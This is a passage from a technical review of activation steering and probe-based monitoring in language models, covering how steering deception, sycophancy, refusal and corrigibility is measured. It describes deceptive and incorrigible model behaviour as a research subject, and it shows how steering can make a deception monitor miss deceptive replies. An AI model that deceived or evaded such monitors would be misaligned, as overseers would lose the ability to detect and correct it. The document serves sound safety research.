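A similar gap appears when researchers change individual neurons. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked it which of the Big Five traits each one measures. They looked for neurons that respond mainly to one trait's statements. To switch the model's answer to a different trait, they set that trait's neurons to very high values and the correct trait's neurons to very low ones.

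When Harada and Hamada changed neurons only at layer 16, the probe's answer switched to the target trait more than 80% of the time for some traits, but the model's own answer almost never did. Changing 30% of the neurons across the whole model switched the model's answer to the target up to about half the time, though for some traits the answer often became Extraversion instead. Harada and Hamada suggest that processing elsewhere in the model counteracts the change. Their evidence is limited because they used the same small set of 60 statements to choose the neurons and to test them.

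*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports an even weaker link in a Gemma model that places bets. The direction tracks whether an earlier gain or loss is settled or exists only on paper. Steering towards "settled" slightly raised the average wager at four strengths, but the median change was zero at each, and steering the other way didn't produce the opposite effect.

In the unsteered data from the same experiment, higher readings along the direction correlated with higher wagers across all prompts. Within matched pairs of prompts, however, the difference in readings only weakly predicted the difference in wagers, so much of the overall correlation could come from other differences between the prompts.

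Some signals that a probe can read may be inherently unsuitable for steering. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicts whether a model's answer will be correct before the model gives it. The author tried seven ways of using this signal to steer the model, including one based on the probe's own weights, and none consistently improved success on new questions. The tests were small, one with only 12 tasks. But the failure makes sense, because predicting that an answer will be wrong doesn't tell the model how to correct it.

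The probe's reading and the model's behaviour did move together in one experiment. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* includes the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. The experimenters searched for steering strengths that made the model switch between rejecting and accepting at chosen points, and the average probe score rose with the intended switching point.

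Part of that rise follows from the equation above. At each setting, decisions to accept still had higher probe scores than decisions to reject. This result is more informative, because adding the same vector to every decision can't create a difference between them. The probe could still be responding to the size of the offer, since better offers are presumably accepted more often. Choosing between accepting and rejecting is also much simpler than writing a deceptive reply.

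### Bajwa and Poesio's comparison of two instruments

The most useful comparison for safety comes from Bajwa and Poesio, who studied deception, high-stakes awareness and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built directions with both difference of means and logistic regression, and compared three ways of combining activations across tokens (pooling): using only the last token, averaging over all tokens, and learning how much weight to give each one (attention pooling). They used attention pooling only with logistic regression, so there were five probes per behaviour.

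The best pooling method depended on where in the text the evidence appeared. For high-stakes awareness in real conversations, the three probes that used every token had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, while the two last-token probes had 0.69. For sycophancy, the last token worked best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on maths questions, because the replies differed only near the end. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with any last-token direction, including the one from their best sycophancy detector.

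They steered five consecutive layers at once, each with its own direction. The residual stream is a running sum, so these shifts accumulate. A coefficient of +1 means one class gap at each layer, but the total shift by the fifth layer could be several gaps.

Bajwa and Poesio's main measure is the normalised indirect effect (NIE), which is based on the model's own answers about transcripts. The model is given an instruction, two worked examples and a transcript without the behaviour (an "off" transcript), and answers YES or NO to whether the behaviour is present. They steer only the transcript's tokens, so steering can affect the answer only through the model's later processing. This makes the NIE a much better test than the score of the probe that supplied the direction. The NIE is the change in PD, the average of P(YES) − P(NO), divided by the PD gap between unsteered off transcripts and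 "on" transcripts, which contain the behaviour. An NIE of 0 means no change and 1 means the full gap. If PD is −0.6 for off transcripts, 0.2 for on transcripts and −0.2 for steered off transcripts, the NIE is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

A large NIE can still be a small change in probability. On high-stakes prompts similar to the training data, the NIE went from −4.30 to +1.57 as the coefficient went from −2 to +2. PD ranges from −1 to 1, so it can change by at most 2, which means an NIE of 1 corresponds to a change in PD of at most 0.34. The NIE of +1.57 is then a rise in PD of at most about 0.53. The NIE would be easier to interpret if papers also gave the unnormalised change.

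The other instrument is a judge. Bajwa and Poesio removed the last reply from each conversation, let the steered model write its own, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score it from 1 to 10. These are the results for the difference-of-means direction:

| Test set | NIE at +1 / +2 | Judge's score at 0 / +1 / +2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, like the training data | 1.54 / 1.57 | 4.08 / 5.88 / 7.54 |
| High-stakes, real conversations | 0.72 / 1.34 | 1.67 / 1.92 / 2.38 |
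| Deception, sales and similar scenarios | 0.00 / 0.05 | 2.12 / 2.00 / 2.92 |
| Deception, role-play | 0.13 / 0.35 | 6.71 / 7.12 / 6.71 |
| Sycophancy, like the training data | −0.53 / 0.68 | 1.08 / 9.71 / 1.00 |
| Sycophancy, maths questions | −0.92 / 0.40 | 1.04 / 9.42 / 1.00 |

The NIE and the judge's score agree best on high-stakes prompts that resemble the training data, where both rise. But the NIE has almost stopped rising at a steering strength of +1, while the judge's score climbs another 1.66 points beyond it. A developer who relied on the NIE would conclude that steering harder adds almost nothing.

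On real conversations, the NIE still reaches +1.34, but the judge's score rises by only 0.71 points, or 9% of the headroom. Steering makes the model much more likely to call a conversation high-stakes, but its replies don't become much more urgent or cautious. Negative coefficients hardly change either measure on these conversations.

For sycophancy at +1, the measures conflict. The model became less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, but the judge scored the model's own replies close to the maximum for sycophancy. Those replies were also much less coherent. In each prompt, a professor states a false belief, so a damaged model that just repeated the professor's sentence would get a high sycophancy score. This explanation is only a guess, but reading the 24 replies would be a quick way to check it.

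The choice of measure also changes which direction looks best. On prompts like the training data, the attention-pooled direction steered sycophancy best by the NIE, reaching +0.81, but its judged score never rose above 1.17 at positive coefficients. For deception in role-play, the logistic direction had almost no effect on the NIE at +1 (−0.02), but it had the highest judged score of the three directions (7.88).

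### How far to trust the judge

Bajwa and Poesio didn't check the judge against human raters, and each average covers only 24 replies. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.6, or somewhat less if both use the same prompts. The rise of 3.46 points on the high-stakes prompts is then far too large to be due to chance, but the rise of 0.71 on real conversations could be due to chance. Most of the differences on deception are also too small to interpret.

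They chose which layers to steer by the NIE, which could have favoured layers that change the model's verdicts over layers that change its writing. A search based on judged replies might have found a wider range. The flat results on new prompts are therefore good evidence that the NIE can't substitute for measuring behaviour, but weak evidence that steering can't change behaviour.

Checking a judge against people is feasible, since Fan and colleagues did it on 600 steered replies and found good agreement. The sample should include replies from every coefficient, because a judge's scores could match people's on fluent text but not on broken text. If the judge scored broken sentences two points too high for sycophancy, a check on unsteered replies would miss the error, which would then look like an effect of steering. Scoring behaviour and coherence in separate calls would also help, because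 Bajwa and Poesio asked for both at once and one score may have influenced the other.

### Whether one direction can do both jobs

The NIE results suggested that the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best for steering it. But that comparison used only a few fixed directions, and some of them may disrupt the model more than others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) built a continuous series of directions and compared them at an equal side effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it.

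With v for the difference of means and Σ for the covariance within each class (how activations vary among examples with the same label), the series is

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and w_λ is the difference of means. As λ falls, w_λ changes direction to separate the two classes more cleanly. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

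A small example shows why probing and steering can need different directions. Suppose the first of two numbers is the concept plus some background variation, and the second is the same background variation alone. The difference of means is (1, 0), since only the first number changes with the concept. A good probe subtracts the second number to cancel the background, so its direction is close to (1, −1). Steering along (1, −1) would put half of the change into the second number, which is unrelated to the concept. If the background has a variance of 1, the formula gives (2, −1) at λ = τ and (11, −1) at λ = 10τ, which is close to the direction of the difference of means.

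Sadeghi and Becker measure the side effect of steering as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences. They set the strength of each direction so that all directions produce the same small change. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the margin between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the odds of positive against negative words after a review.

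The best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the six combinations of model and concept. Probing worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ. Repeating the test at ten depths gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations.

How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two was 27% to 56% stronger. When the probe and the steering used the same texts, that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The difference of means therefore looks like a reasonable default for steering, but alternatives are worth testing.

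The control for side effects is narrow, because two directions that disturb 200 neutral sentences equally could differ greatly in how much they harm long replies or answers to maths problems. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge this, and also point out that a larger answer margin need not change which answer the model gives.

They did test generated answers for one further concept, "unknown", using questions about little-known facts. Steering towards it made the models say more often that they didn't know. On questions they had been getting wrong with varying answers, the rate rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 2 to 5 points on questions where they consistently repeated the same error. In this test, the probe direction did about as well as the difference of means in Qwen and Gemma, but clearly worse in Llama. The separation between reading a concept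 and steering it may therefore matter less for some concepts, even when measured on generated answers.

A good layer for reading a concept can be a poor layer for steering it. Bajwa and Poesio detected high-stakes awareness best at layer 20 but steered it at layers 6 to 10. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports no general rule in speech-recognition models. The correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was almost exactly zero for speaker gender in Whisper, but 0.64 for speaker age in HuBERT.

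### Carrying a direction from one model to another

If a direction worked equally well in several models, developers could reuse a measured range instead of measuring it again for each model. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether directions carry over in this way by fitting linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text.

Steering vectors and probes need different conversions between model A and model B. A steering vector shifts activations, so the researchers pass it through the map from A to B. A probe scores activations, so they convert model B's activations back into model A's space and score them there. In practice, they do this by multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of the map from B to A.

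Probes kept 81% to 91% of the new model's above-chance AUROC. Steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own difference of means, and did worse than the matching probe in 11 of 12 cases. A shared deception monitor therefore looks more promising than a shared steering vector, and a developer should measure the range again in each model.

This is a tendency, not a firm result. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. The cases also overlap, since they come from only three models and two concepts. Part of the loss in steering could come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text. A share of AUROC also isn't directly comparable to a share of steering effect, especially when the AUROCs are close to their maximum.

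### What would settle the dispute

Training a separate probe on other examples would help, but it isn't enough. If the probe's weights partly align with the steering vector, its score at the steered layer still rises automatically. Moving the probe to a later layer doesn't fully solve this either, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward.

It would be cleaner to let the steered model finish its reply, then run the finished text through the unsteered model and read the separate probe there. The added vector is absent from that second pass, so the score can change only if the text has changed. As far as I can tell, none of these experiments does this, though it would require only one extra pass per reply.

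Researchers should give the same replies to a judge they have checked against human ratings. If the judge's score and the separate probe's reading both rise with the coefficient, steering has very probably changed the behaviour. If only the original probe's reading rises while steering is on, steering has changed little besides that reading. If the judge's score rises but the separate probe's reading doesn't, people need to read the replies, because either instrument could be wrong.

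The prompts should also come from the setting where the developer plans to use the control. For high-stakes awareness, the same direction covered 58% of the headroom on prompts like the training data but 9% on real conversations. A range measured on short synthetic prompts would be a bad guide for a product where people have long conversations.

### Choosing an instrument for a monitor or a control

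Bajwa and Poesio suggest that someone building a monitor should care about how the model perceives a transcript, while someone intervening should care about what it writes. I think this is right for a control. A developer who wants less deception should measure deception in generated replies, using a judge whose ratings have been checked against people's, and use probe scores and the NIE as quick ways to decide which settings to try.

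A more direct test of a monitor is how well it detects the behaviour in unsteered text at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Detection at that rate can be much worse than one would expect from the AUROC. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe for deception in role-play had an AUROC of 0.706, but it caught only 8% of deceptive replies at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

In tests of evaluation awareness, unlike other interventions, the developer wants to change what the model perceives. A judge reading the replies may not be able to tell whether the model still detects a test, so a separate probe or the model's own answer about whether it is being tested is useful alongside a measure of its behavior.

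Steering can make a probe-based monitor miss deceptive replies when a developer runs both together. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 3, and a deceptive reply would normally score 5. Steering against deception along the probe's direction might subtract 4 from every score. The reply would then score 1 and raise no alarm, even if it were still deceptive. The developer would have to recalibrate the threshold with steering on, or run the monitor on the finished text in an unsteered copy of the model.

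## What can be measured when the baseline is near zero

Developers train chat models not to deceive people or help with dangerous requests. When that training works, the unsteered model almost never misbehaves on ordinary prompts, so even a perfect judge would find almost no misbehavior for steering to remove. The lower side of the response curve is then flat however well the steering works. This floor effect limits only the measurement of decreases, because the model's score can still rise across almost the whole scale.

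Small rates still matter in a widely used product. A model that deceives people in 0.1% of conversations does so 1,000 times in every million, and a control that lowered the rate to 0.01% would prevent 900 of those cases. A test with 200 prompts would usually find no cases at either rate.

### The same push at different baselines

Percentage points are a poor measure of how hard steering pushes on a rare behaviour. A better unit is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the behaviour. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50% and about −4.6 when p is 1%. If a model chooses between two answers, the log-odds equal the score of one answer minus the score of the other. Steering that lowers this difference by 2 therefore lowers the log-odds by 2 at any baseline, but the change in probability depends on where it started:

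| Baseline | After a shift of −2 | After a shift of +2 | Fall | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 88% | 38 points | 38 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 45% | 8.5 points | 35 points |
| 1% | 0.14% | 6.9% | 0.86 points | 5.9 points |
| 0.1% | 0.014% | 0.73% | 0.086 points | 0.63 points |

From a baseline of 1%, steering with equal strength in both directions raises the rate about seven times as much as it lowers it. Someone who saw only the percentages could wrongly conclude that steering is much better at causing the behaviour than at preventing it. Near 100%, a ceiling effect reverses the pattern.

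The table assumes that every prompt has the same probability of misbehaviour. Suppose instead that the model misbehaves half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. The baseline is still 1%, but a shift of −2 lowers it to 0.24% and a shift of +2 raises it only to 1.8%, so the rate moves by the same amount in both directions. To work out the size of the shift from average rates, researchers therefore also need to know whether the misbehaviour comes from a few prompts or is spread over all of them.

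### Zero cases in 200 prompts

Suppose a developer tests 200 prompts and finds 0 deceptive replies without steering, 0 with steering against deception and 60 with steering towards it. The upward range is 30 percentage points and the downward range is zero. The measured headroom for a decrease is also zero, so the share of it that steering covers is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

Finding no cases doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

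(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a developer finds no deceptive replies to 200 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.5%, or roughly 3/n for n prompts. The bound is the same if the replies steered against deception also include no deceptive ones. Steering could therefore have cut the rate from 1% to 0.1%. With those rates, the developer would still see zero deceptive replies in both sets about 11% of the time, so the two zeros are only weak evidence against a tenfold reduction.

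The upward result is much more informative, since 60 cases in 200 put the rate between about 24% and 37%. A rise from at most 1.5% to 30% is a log-odds shift of at least 3.3. If steering downward produced a shift of the same size, even a baseline of 1.5% would fall to about 0.05%, or one case in roughly 1,900 prompts. Two hundred prompts are far too few to detect that drop.

The bound is also too low if the replies aren't independent. If the developer samples ten replies to each of 20 questions, and the behaviour depends mostly on the question, then 200 zeros give little more information than 20 zeros, for which the bound is 14%.

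To tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the usual normal approximation gives the number of prompts for each condition as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.1% rate takes roughly 1,050 prompts with steering and 1,050 without. This is slightly too low, because the approximation works badly when one condition produces only about one case. A standard continuity correction raises the number to about 1,270 in each condition.

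By the same formula, detecting a shift of −2 in log-odds takes about 20 prompts per condition when the baseline is 50% and nearly 1,200 when it is 1%.

### Three explanations for a flat lower side

When a curve stays level at negative coefficients, the behaviour may have had no room to fall, in which case the developer needs other prompts. Alternatively, steering may have had no effect, which calls for a better direction or layer, or the measurement may have been too coarse to detect the change, which calls for a better judge or more replies.

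Bajwa and Poesio's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seem to include more than one of these cases. The table gives their judge's scores, from 1 to 10, for negative coefficients of the difference-of-means direction:

| Test set | Behaviour at −2 / −1 / −0.5 / 0 | Coherence at −2 / 0 |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, like the training data | 2.46 / 3.08 / 3.54 / 4.08 | 5.83 / 4.17 |
| High-stakes, real conversations | 1.58 / 1.79 / 1.79 / 1.67 | 7.21 / 6.21 |
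| Deception, sales and similar scenarios | 2.42 / 2.21 / 2.46 / 2.12 | 3.96 / 5.08 |
| Deception, role-play | 7.96 / 6.46 / 6.17 / 6.71 | 2.96 / 6.25 |
| Sycophancy, like the training data | 1.00 / 1.83 / 1.08 / 1.08 | 1.00 / 8.58 |
| Sycophancy, maths questions | 1.00 / 1.04 / 1.00 / 1.04 | 1.00 / 8.17 |

The baseline sycophancy score averaged 1.04 over 24 replies, equivalent to 23 scores of 1 and one score of 2, so steering could lower it by at most 0.04 points. At −2, the score fell to 1.00, but this isn't evidence that steering suppressed sycophancy, because coherence also fell to 1.00, meaning the model had stopped writing sensible text. Steering towards sycophancy at +2 gave the same two scores.

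When scores start at the bottom of the scale, errors can only raise the average. When Bajwa and Poesio steered away from sycophancy with the attention-pooled direction, the judged sycophancy of replies to maths questions rose from 1.04 to 2.00. Steering could really have had the reverse of its intended effect, but any disturbance that changes a few replies would have a similar effect on the score.

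On prompts like the training data, the baseline score for high-stakes awareness was high enough to fall. It fell steadily as the coefficient became more negative, which shows that negative coefficients can work. Coherence rose as the score fell, so damage to the model doesn't explain the drop.

Bajwa and Poesio attribute the irregular negative side of their curves to every steered item already lacking the behaviour, which is true of the transcripts they asked the model to judge but not of the replies it wrote to the role-play prompts. The judge gave those replies 6.71 for deception before any steering, so the score could have fallen by 5.71 points, but no direction lowered it steadily. The lowest of the nine results at negative coefficients was 5.58, a fall of about two standard errors if the scores of individual replies have a standard deviation of 2 points. Steering may have had no effect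 here, or 24 replies may have been too few to show a modest one.

The shape of the curves can help identify a floor. Bajwa and Poesio's other measure, the normalised indirect effect, uses the model's own yes-or-no verdict on a transcript. For real conversations, all three directions levelled off at −0.07 or −0.08. They would be unlikely to stop at nearly the same value unless they had reached the bottom of the scale. The model was probably already almost certain that these conversations were low-stakes.

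### Weaker suppression where there is room

The three models steered in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* were already highly corrigible, so the experimenters avoided a floor by steering them towards incorrigibility instead. The models come from the Llama 3.2, Mistral and OLMo 2 families and have 3 to 7 billion parameters. The experimenters needed a strong effect to start with because they wanted to see how much bad training data weakens steering. These results are of little use to a developer who wants to make such a model more corrigible.

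A floor effect may not fully explain why steering towards corrigibility did less. The study's standard measure is the difference between the scores of two answers, which has no upper or lower limit. If the experimenters used it for this comparison, no floor limited the measured effect, and steering towards corrigibility was also weaker inside the model.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) also hints that suppression can be weaker than amplification. It compares boosting activation units that help LLaMA2-7B-Chat answer commonsense questions with damping units that don't. Both methods start from the same accuracy, so they have the same room to improve. On the COPA benchmark, boosting raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.8%, while damping raised it to 71.6%. The gap was smaller on BoolQ, where boosting raised accuracy from 70.5% to 75.6% and damping raised it to 73.4%. It almost disappeared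 on WinoGrande, where accuracy rose from 50.9% to 53.3% with boosting and 53.1% with damping.

The proposed explanation is that language models change their predictions mainly by promoting some tokens, and much less by suppressing others. This is weak evidence about safety steering, because the method rescales individual units instead of subtracting a concept direction. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a direction that can raise a concept a lot could lower it as much if the baseline were higher.

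### Recording an effect that never appears

Researchers also have to decide what to record when no coefficient they test has a large enough effect. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered models towards refusal with features from sparse autoencoders. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient, up to 20, that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. If none did, they recorded the feature as censored, which means only that the coefficient it needs is above 20.

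The share of censored features ranged from zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 46% at a late layer of Gemma-2-9B-it. When Khan and colleagues steered with the censored Gemma features at a coefficient of −20, refusals fell substantially, so recording those features as having no effect would have been wrong. The share also depends on the threshold. In one set-up with Gemma-2-2B-it, 3% of features failed to raise refusals by 5 points and 30% failed to raise them by 20.

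*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) sets an effect to zero if it fails a significance test. This keeps noise out of the forecasts, but a zero can then mean either that steering doesn't affect the behaviour or that the behaviour had no room to fall. A developer who wants to rule out a side effect would also need the confidence interval and the baseline.

The refusal experiments also show how an insensitive measure can miss an effect. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". In a check on 160 replies, the search found only 46 of 80 refusals. At that detection rate, the true refusal rate would have to rise by about 17 points for the measured rate to rise by 10.

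The judge also wrongly flagged one of the 80 replies that weren't refusals. A false-alarm rate of about 1% hardly matters for a common behaviour, but it keeps the measured rate of a rare one above about 1%, however rare the behaviour is. A judge with the same error rates would measure a fall from 1% to 0.1% as a fall from 1.8% to 1.3%. Confirming that difference would take about 9,400 prompts per condition, instead of 1,050 with an error-free judge. It is therefore worth estimating the judge's false-alarm rate before running a large test, using several hundred replies that people have confirmed to be harmless.

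### Two models with the same baseline of 0%

A behaviour can also stay at 0% even when it has plenty of room to rise. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictitious characters with two traits each. One character explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their friends. Neither the original model nor the model trained on these documents discouraged friendships in ordinary testing.

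Hahm and colleagues then steered both models towards the first trait, such as the rubber-duck style, and measured the second. In the original model, the second trait stayed at 0% at every layer and coefficient they tested. In the trained models it reached 60%, 90% and 70% for the three characters. The traits had 100 points of headroom throughout, so a floor or ceiling can't explain the difference.

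Each setting covered only ten questions with one reply each, and zero cases in ten leaves an upper bound of 26% on the true rate. The figures for the trained models are somewhat too high because they are the highest from a search over many settings. But zeros at every setting in one model and rates of 60% or more in the other are hard to attribute to chance.

A near-zero baseline is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour will be hard to bring out by steering. A developer who tested only the unsteered models would have found no difference between them.

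### Prompts that bring out the behaviour

The most direct way around a near-zero baseline is to test downward steering on prompts where the model misbehaves. Glover's honesty test did this with prompts that ordered the model to hide a problem, and few unsteered replies were honest. On ordinary questions, the model was presumably honest already, so the same steering would have had little to improve.

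The result then depends on the chosen prompts. Hahm and colleagues gave their trained models system prompts that described the first trait and didn't mention the second. The second trait appeared in 45% to 56% of replies on average, but rates for individual wordings ranged from 21% to 73%. For one character, three similar sentences about an interest in quantum mechanics gave rates of 58%, 62% and 21%. With the third sentence, steering could lower the rate by at most 21 percentage points, about a third of the maximum possible drop with the second.

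If a prompt orders the model to deceive, steering could reduce deception by making the model worse at following instructions. Testing whether the steered model still obeys harmless instructions would help rule this out. Prompts that create a motive to deceive without ordering it are closer to the case that worries developers, but they are harder to write and usually produce lower rates of deception.

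Another option for measuring downward steering is to search a large set of ordinary prompts and keep those on which the model misbehaves. At a baseline of 1%, a developer would have to try about 10,000 prompts to keep 100. Fan and colleagues used an equivalent filter for upward steering, excluding combinations of prompt and concept that succeeded without steering. For example, a request to summarise an academic paper already produced formal academic prose. Excluding such cases avoids counting successes that steering didn't cause.

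Selecting prompts in this way can also create a false reduction. Suppose the model misbehaves 10% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts. One reply to each prompt gives about 100 cases of misbehavior. If the developer keeps only those prompts and samples new replies with steering on, the measured rate falls from 100% to about 10% even if steering does nothing. Measuring the baseline again with fresh, unsteered replies to the selected prompts avoids this error.

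### Models trained to misbehave

Developers can also train a version of the model that shows the behaviour often. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned their document-trained models on the first trait alone, and the second trait then appeared in 23% to 93% of replies across Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B.

They used this to test unlearning, a suppression method that trains a model to make chosen replies less likely. They used it to remove the second trait from Qwen3.5-9B, then fine-tuned the model on the first trait as before. The second trait appeared in none of 100 replies for each character, compared with 49% to 93% without unlearning. A test before the fine-tuning would have shown no benefit from unlearning, because the rate would have been 0% with or without it.

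The drawback is that the trained model is no longer the one the developer plans to release. Hahm and colleagues' steering results suggest that this matters, because training on documents greatly changed how the model responded to steering even though the baseline stayed at 0%. The downward range measured in a model trained to deceive might therefore be a poor estimate of the original model's range. Such models are more useful for checking that a method can work at all and for testing whether a judge detects a real reduction.

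### A separate test for each direction

Bajwa and Poesio recommend testing suppression separately, on items that show the behaviour and with its own denominator. They point out that Marks and Tegmark did this in earlier work on true and false statements. For upward steering, the share added is the normalised indirect effect with behaviour rates in place of the model's verdicts. For downward steering, the matching measure is

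share removed = (on rate − steered on rate) / (on rate − off rate)

The on rate is how often the behaviour appears in unsteered replies to prompts that bring it out, and the off rate is how often it appears in unsteered replies to matched prompts that don't. Suppose these rates are 80% and 5%, a gap of 75 percentage points. If steering towards the behaviour raises the off rate to 35%, it adds 30 points, or 40% of the gap. If steering against it lowers the on rate to 35%, it removes 45 points, or 60% of the gap.

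With this design, steering has as much room to raise the concept as to lower it. But the developer needs matched prompts, and the shares become unstable if the two rates are close together. The two results also can't go on a single response curve, because their baselines differ. Anyone reporting a steering range that combines the upward number from one set of prompts with the downward number from another should therefore say so and give both baselines.

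### Log-odds and token probabilities

Token probabilities can show changes too small to appear in a count of replies. If steering lowers the probability of a deceptive answer from 1% to 0.1%, the log-odds fall from −4.6 to −6.9. Reading these probabilities takes one pass over the prompt for each steering setting, while sampling would take about a thousand replies per setting.

Log-odds calculated from counts don't have this advantage, because they are minus infinity when there are zero cases. A common fix adds 0.5 to both the number of cases and the number of non-cases, but then the shift depends on the sample size. In the example with 0 unsteered and 60 steered cases out of 200, the corrected upward shift is 5.1. With 0 and 600 out of 2,000, the rates are the same, but the shift is 7.4.

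Even log-odds from token probabilities can make a trivial change look large. A fall from one in a million to one in a billion is about the same shift in log-odds as a fall from 50% to 0.1%. Averages over prompts can mislead for the same reason. If one prompt stays at 50% while another falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average log-odds drop by 2.3, but the average rate stays at about 25%. Developers should look separately at the prompts with the highest rates, because those produce most of the harm.

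Token probabilities also cover only fixed answers, not long replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* compared its score difference with the percentage of questions on which the model chose the behaviour and with a judge's ratings of written replies. All three showed mostly the same effects of bad data on steering, though the percentages and the judge's ratings were noisier. This agreement may not hold for behaviours that are rare in written replies.

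A developer can also use log-odds to estimate the effect of steering on ordinary prompts from its effect on prompts that bring out the behaviour. If steering lowers the rate from 60% to 10% on prompts that bring it out, the log-odds shift by −2.6. The same shift would lower a 1% baseline on ordinary prompts to about 0.07%. This assumes that steering shifts the log-odds equally on both kinds of prompt. Since its effect varies widely between prompts, the estimate is more useful for planning a sample size than as a result.

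Probabilities can make ratings finer too. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate their own states, such as happiness, from 0 to 9. They averaged the ten digits weighted by their probabilities instead of sampling one digit. If a model gives 0 a probability of 90% and 1 a probability of 10%, the rating is 0.1, while a sampled answer would usually be 0.

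The same calculation on a judge's score would pick up small differences between replies whose scores all round to 1, but it wouldn't help if the replies contained no misbehaviour. Developers also shouldn't ask the steered model to rate itself, since Martorell and Bianchi found that models' self-ratings were only weakly related to their states as measured by probes before the question.

### Forced choice between two texts

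A judge that scores every reply 1 out of 10 may still be able to identify which of two replies is worse. Martorell and Bianchi used pairwise comparisons to check their probes. For each of 20 messages, they generated one reply with a steering coefficient of −α and one with +α, and had a judge choose which better expressed the concept. The judge chose the positively steered reply 63% to 97% of the time across models and concepts, where chance is 50%.

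This comparison can't separate the effects of negative and positive steering. If the negative coefficient did nothing and the positive one had a strong effect, the judge would still choose correctly almost every time. To measure suppression, a developer has to compare negatively steered replies with unsteered ones. With 20 such pairs, the judge would have to favour the same condition in at least 15 for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

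Even then, the percentage of correct choices doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves. When both replies are honest, the judge still has to choose one, and it may pick the vaguer or shorter one. Letting it answer "no difference" would reduce this problem. The method could also work less well for deception. Martorell and Bianchi's concepts were emotional or attentional states, which affect the tone of a whole reply, while a lie may be confined to one sentence.

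### Larger samples

A bigger test needs no change to the prompts, the model or the instrument, so its result applies most directly to the planned use, but it requires many more replies. Bajwa and Poesio judged 24 replies per setting, and zero cases of a behaviour in 24 replies would leave an upper bound of 12% on its rate. For one direction and one behaviour, testing seven coefficients takes 168 replies at 24 per coefficient and 7,350 at 1,050 per coefficient.

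*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* used about 128,000 generations per model and scored each generation on 67 behaviours. If the experimenters steered towards all 67, they had about 1,900 generations per target, divided among several coefficients. Even in a study this large, it would be hard to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.1% at a single setting.

A developer can avoid most of this sampling by using the large sample only for the final test. Token probabilities and prompts that bring out the behaviour are good enough for choosing a direction and a coefficient. The final test then compares only the unsteered model and the chosen setting, which together need about 2,100 replies at a baseline of 1%. At a baseline of 0.1%, showing a fall to 0.01% would take about 21,000.

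## What mathematical and statistical guarantees can cover

Testing thousands of replies can show how often a steered model misbehaves on prompts like the ones tested. Some researchers have tried to prove guarantees that would hold for any prompt. Their proofs are about the model's activations, and extending them to the text it writes requires further assumptions.

### Keeping activations inside an allowed region

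*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) distinguishes steering, which pushes a model in a desired direction, from control, which guarantees that a quantity stays within stated limits. Its method, linear semantic control, limits a probe's score.

They train a probe at each layer to predict how a separate classifier would rate the text, for example how likely it is to be toxic. The probe's score for an activation x is w·x, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability. The developer chooses a maximum probability p, which corresponds to a maximum score

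c = ln(p / (1 − p))

The allowed region is every activation with w·x ≤ c. While the model writes, the method checks the score at each controlled layer and leaves the activation alone if it is within the limit. If the score is too high, the method adds

θ = ((c − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w

Suppose w = (2, 0), which has length 2, and the activation is (1.5, 4). The score is 3. If the maximum allowed score is 1, the shift is (−1, 0), which has length 1. The new activation is (0.5, 4), with a score of 1.

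The proof that the activation always ends inside the region takes one line:

w·(x + θ) = w·x + (c − w·x) = c

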